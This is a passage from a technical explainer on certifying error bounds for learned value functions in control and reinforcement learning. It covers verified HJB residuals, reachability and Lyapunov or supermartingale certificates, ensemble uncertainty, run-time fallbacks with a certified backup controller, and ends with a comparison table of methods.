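When the dynamics are known, software can check a residual over a whole region instead of at sampled points. A verifier divides the region into boxes, computes bounds on the network's output and slopes in each box, and subdivides boxes where the bounds are too loose. If it succeeds, the residual bound holds at every state in the region, including those absent from the training data.

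Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, does this for control in continuous time, where the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation plays the part of the Bellman equation. The value is the total future cost, without discounting. Residuals could then add up to infinity along a path even if each is tiny, so Liu requires the residual at every state to be at most ε times the part of the running cost that depends on the state. Adding up along a path gives

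|V̂(s) − V*(s)| ≤ εV*(s),

and the controller derived from V̂ costs at most 2ε/(1−ε) times V* more than the best one. The result holds on a region enclosed by a level of V̂ and lying strictly inside the verified area.

For a pendulum with two state variables and a network of 400 hidden units, the verifier certified ε = 0.00022 in about two minutes on one high-end GPU. The predicted cost is therefore within 0.022% of the optimum everywhere in the verified region. With 800 units, ε fell to 0.00014 and verification took about 11 minutes. Liu reports that higher dimensions remain challenging.

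*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) certifies a value function that describes which states a system can reach within a time limit. The worst-case error is at most the error at the final time plus the largest residual multiplied by the remaining time. The method alternates between checking and training. For a 16-neuron network describing a point mass with a position and a velocity, a solver certified an error bound of 0.3 in 23 minutes but found a counterexample to 0.27 within 22 seconds. After further training with a tenth of the samples near that counterexample, the solver certified 0.27 and then 0.243. A bound of 0.243 is still large, because the function that defines the initial set has a minimum of only −0.5.

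Methods can handle much larger problems without a full check. *Monotone Neural Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional First-Order Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman Equations* (2026) reports experiments with up to 1,024 dimensions. Its error bound includes terms for the residual, errors in a learned dynamics model, and paths that leave the region under study. The paper separates its proved bounds from quantities computed on finite validation sets, which can miss narrow spikes.

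Some certificates hold even when the learned values are inaccurate. A Lyapunov function is zero at a target state and positive elsewhere, and it decreases along every path, which proves that the system approaches the target. Liu shows that if the residual stays below a certain limit, the learned cost function is a Lyapunov function under its own controller, even when it overstates the true cost.

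For random dynamics, a supermartingale certificate bounds the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. It is a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and doesn't rise on average in one step from any safe state. If a path from s stops when it first reaches an unsafe state, the average of B at any step can't exceed B(s), so the probability of reaching one is at most B(s). If a robot earns 1 per step until it falls, its value is at least (1 − B(s))/(1−γ). With B(s) = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, that is 9.8 out of a possible 10. The verifier has to check the average of B over next states throughout the region and count leaving the region as unsafe.

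All these proofs apply only to the dynamics in the verifier's equations. If the real floor is more slippery than the modeled one, the certificate may not hold for the robot.

### Why uncertainty scores only warn

A common alternative is to train several networks from different random starts and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Disagreement is often higher in unfamiliar states, so it is a useful warning. But networks with the same architecture and data can make the same mistake. In the cart example, several ReLU networks could all continue the same wrong straight line or drift to the same average.

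Any score computed only from the log and the networks is the same for two tasks that have identical logs but different values in an unseen state. It can therefore give a useful error bound for that state only under an assumption that rules out one of the tasks.

### What to do at run time

A score for how unfamiliar a state is can trigger a cautious response even without a guarantee. The score might come from ensemble disagreement, the distance to the nearest training state in some set of features, or a separate network trained to recognise familiar inputs.

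A detector's threshold for flagging unfamiliar states is hard to set when those states are rare. Suppose one state in a thousand is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of those but also 1% of familiar states. In 100,000 states, it raises 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, and misses 5 unfamiliar states. This may be acceptable if a false alarm means a short stop, but if it means calling a human, people will probably start to ignore the alarms.

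The fallback also has to work in the state where the robot uses it. Emergency braking works poorly on ice, and a drone can't safely stop its motors in midair. A stronger design defines in advance a region from which a simple backup controller is certified to be safe. Before each action, the robot checks whether every next state its model allows lies inside this region. If not, the backup controller takes over while the robot is still inside it. The learned values then affect how well the robot performs, but safety depends on the certificate and the model's limits. The robot may therefore avoid a good hallway because it is uncertified.

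Engineers can also recreate the state at each handover in a simulator or under supervision and measure the value error there. If returns lie between 0 and 10, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 738 independent runs are enough to estimate that state's value to within 0.5 with 95% confidence. If nothing is random, one run is enough. This bound requires no assumptions about the network or neighbouring states, but it works only because the state is no longer unseen. States with high predicted values and little data deserve priority.

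| Method | What engineers compute | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What remains in an unseen state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual | Largest residual E | Value error at most E/(1−γ) | A limit on the residual in every reachable state | Full bound if rewards and transitions there are known, otherwise none |
| Two-sided bound for soft Q-learning | Smallest and largest signed residual | Interval for the optimal value | Extremes over the whole space, or smoothness and dense samples | Same interval formula, if the extremes include that state |
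| UVIP | A policy's value and an upper bound from simulated steps | Interval for the optimal value, with high probability | A simulator for any state and action, and smoothness | A wider interval that grows with distance from the samples |
| Anchor states | Values at anchors and amplification factor C | Error at most (1 + C)ε with exact anchor values | A linear fit within ε everywhere, and a simulator | Full bound, if ε is right |
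| Pessimistic offline learning | Lowest value consistent with the log | Lower bound on the policy's return | Realizability and completeness | Often only the lowest possible value |
| Robust MDP | Worst case over a set of transitions | Lower bound on the return | The set contains the true transitions | Full bound, if the set is right there |
| Conformal prediction | A quantile of past errors | Chosen coverage, on average over states | Same distribution, or known weights | Average coverage if the state could occur in calibration, otherwise an infinite interval |
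| Verified certificate | A condition checked over a whole region | Limits on the value or on the chance of failure | Correct dynamics, and paths that stay in the region | Full bound inside the region, none outside |
| Ensemble or other score | Disagreement or unfamiliarity | Nothing by itself | – | A warning that may fail |
| Run-time fallback | An alarm, or a check that the backup still works | Safety, if the backup region is certified | A valid model, and a handover in time | Protection from some bad actions, but no value bound |
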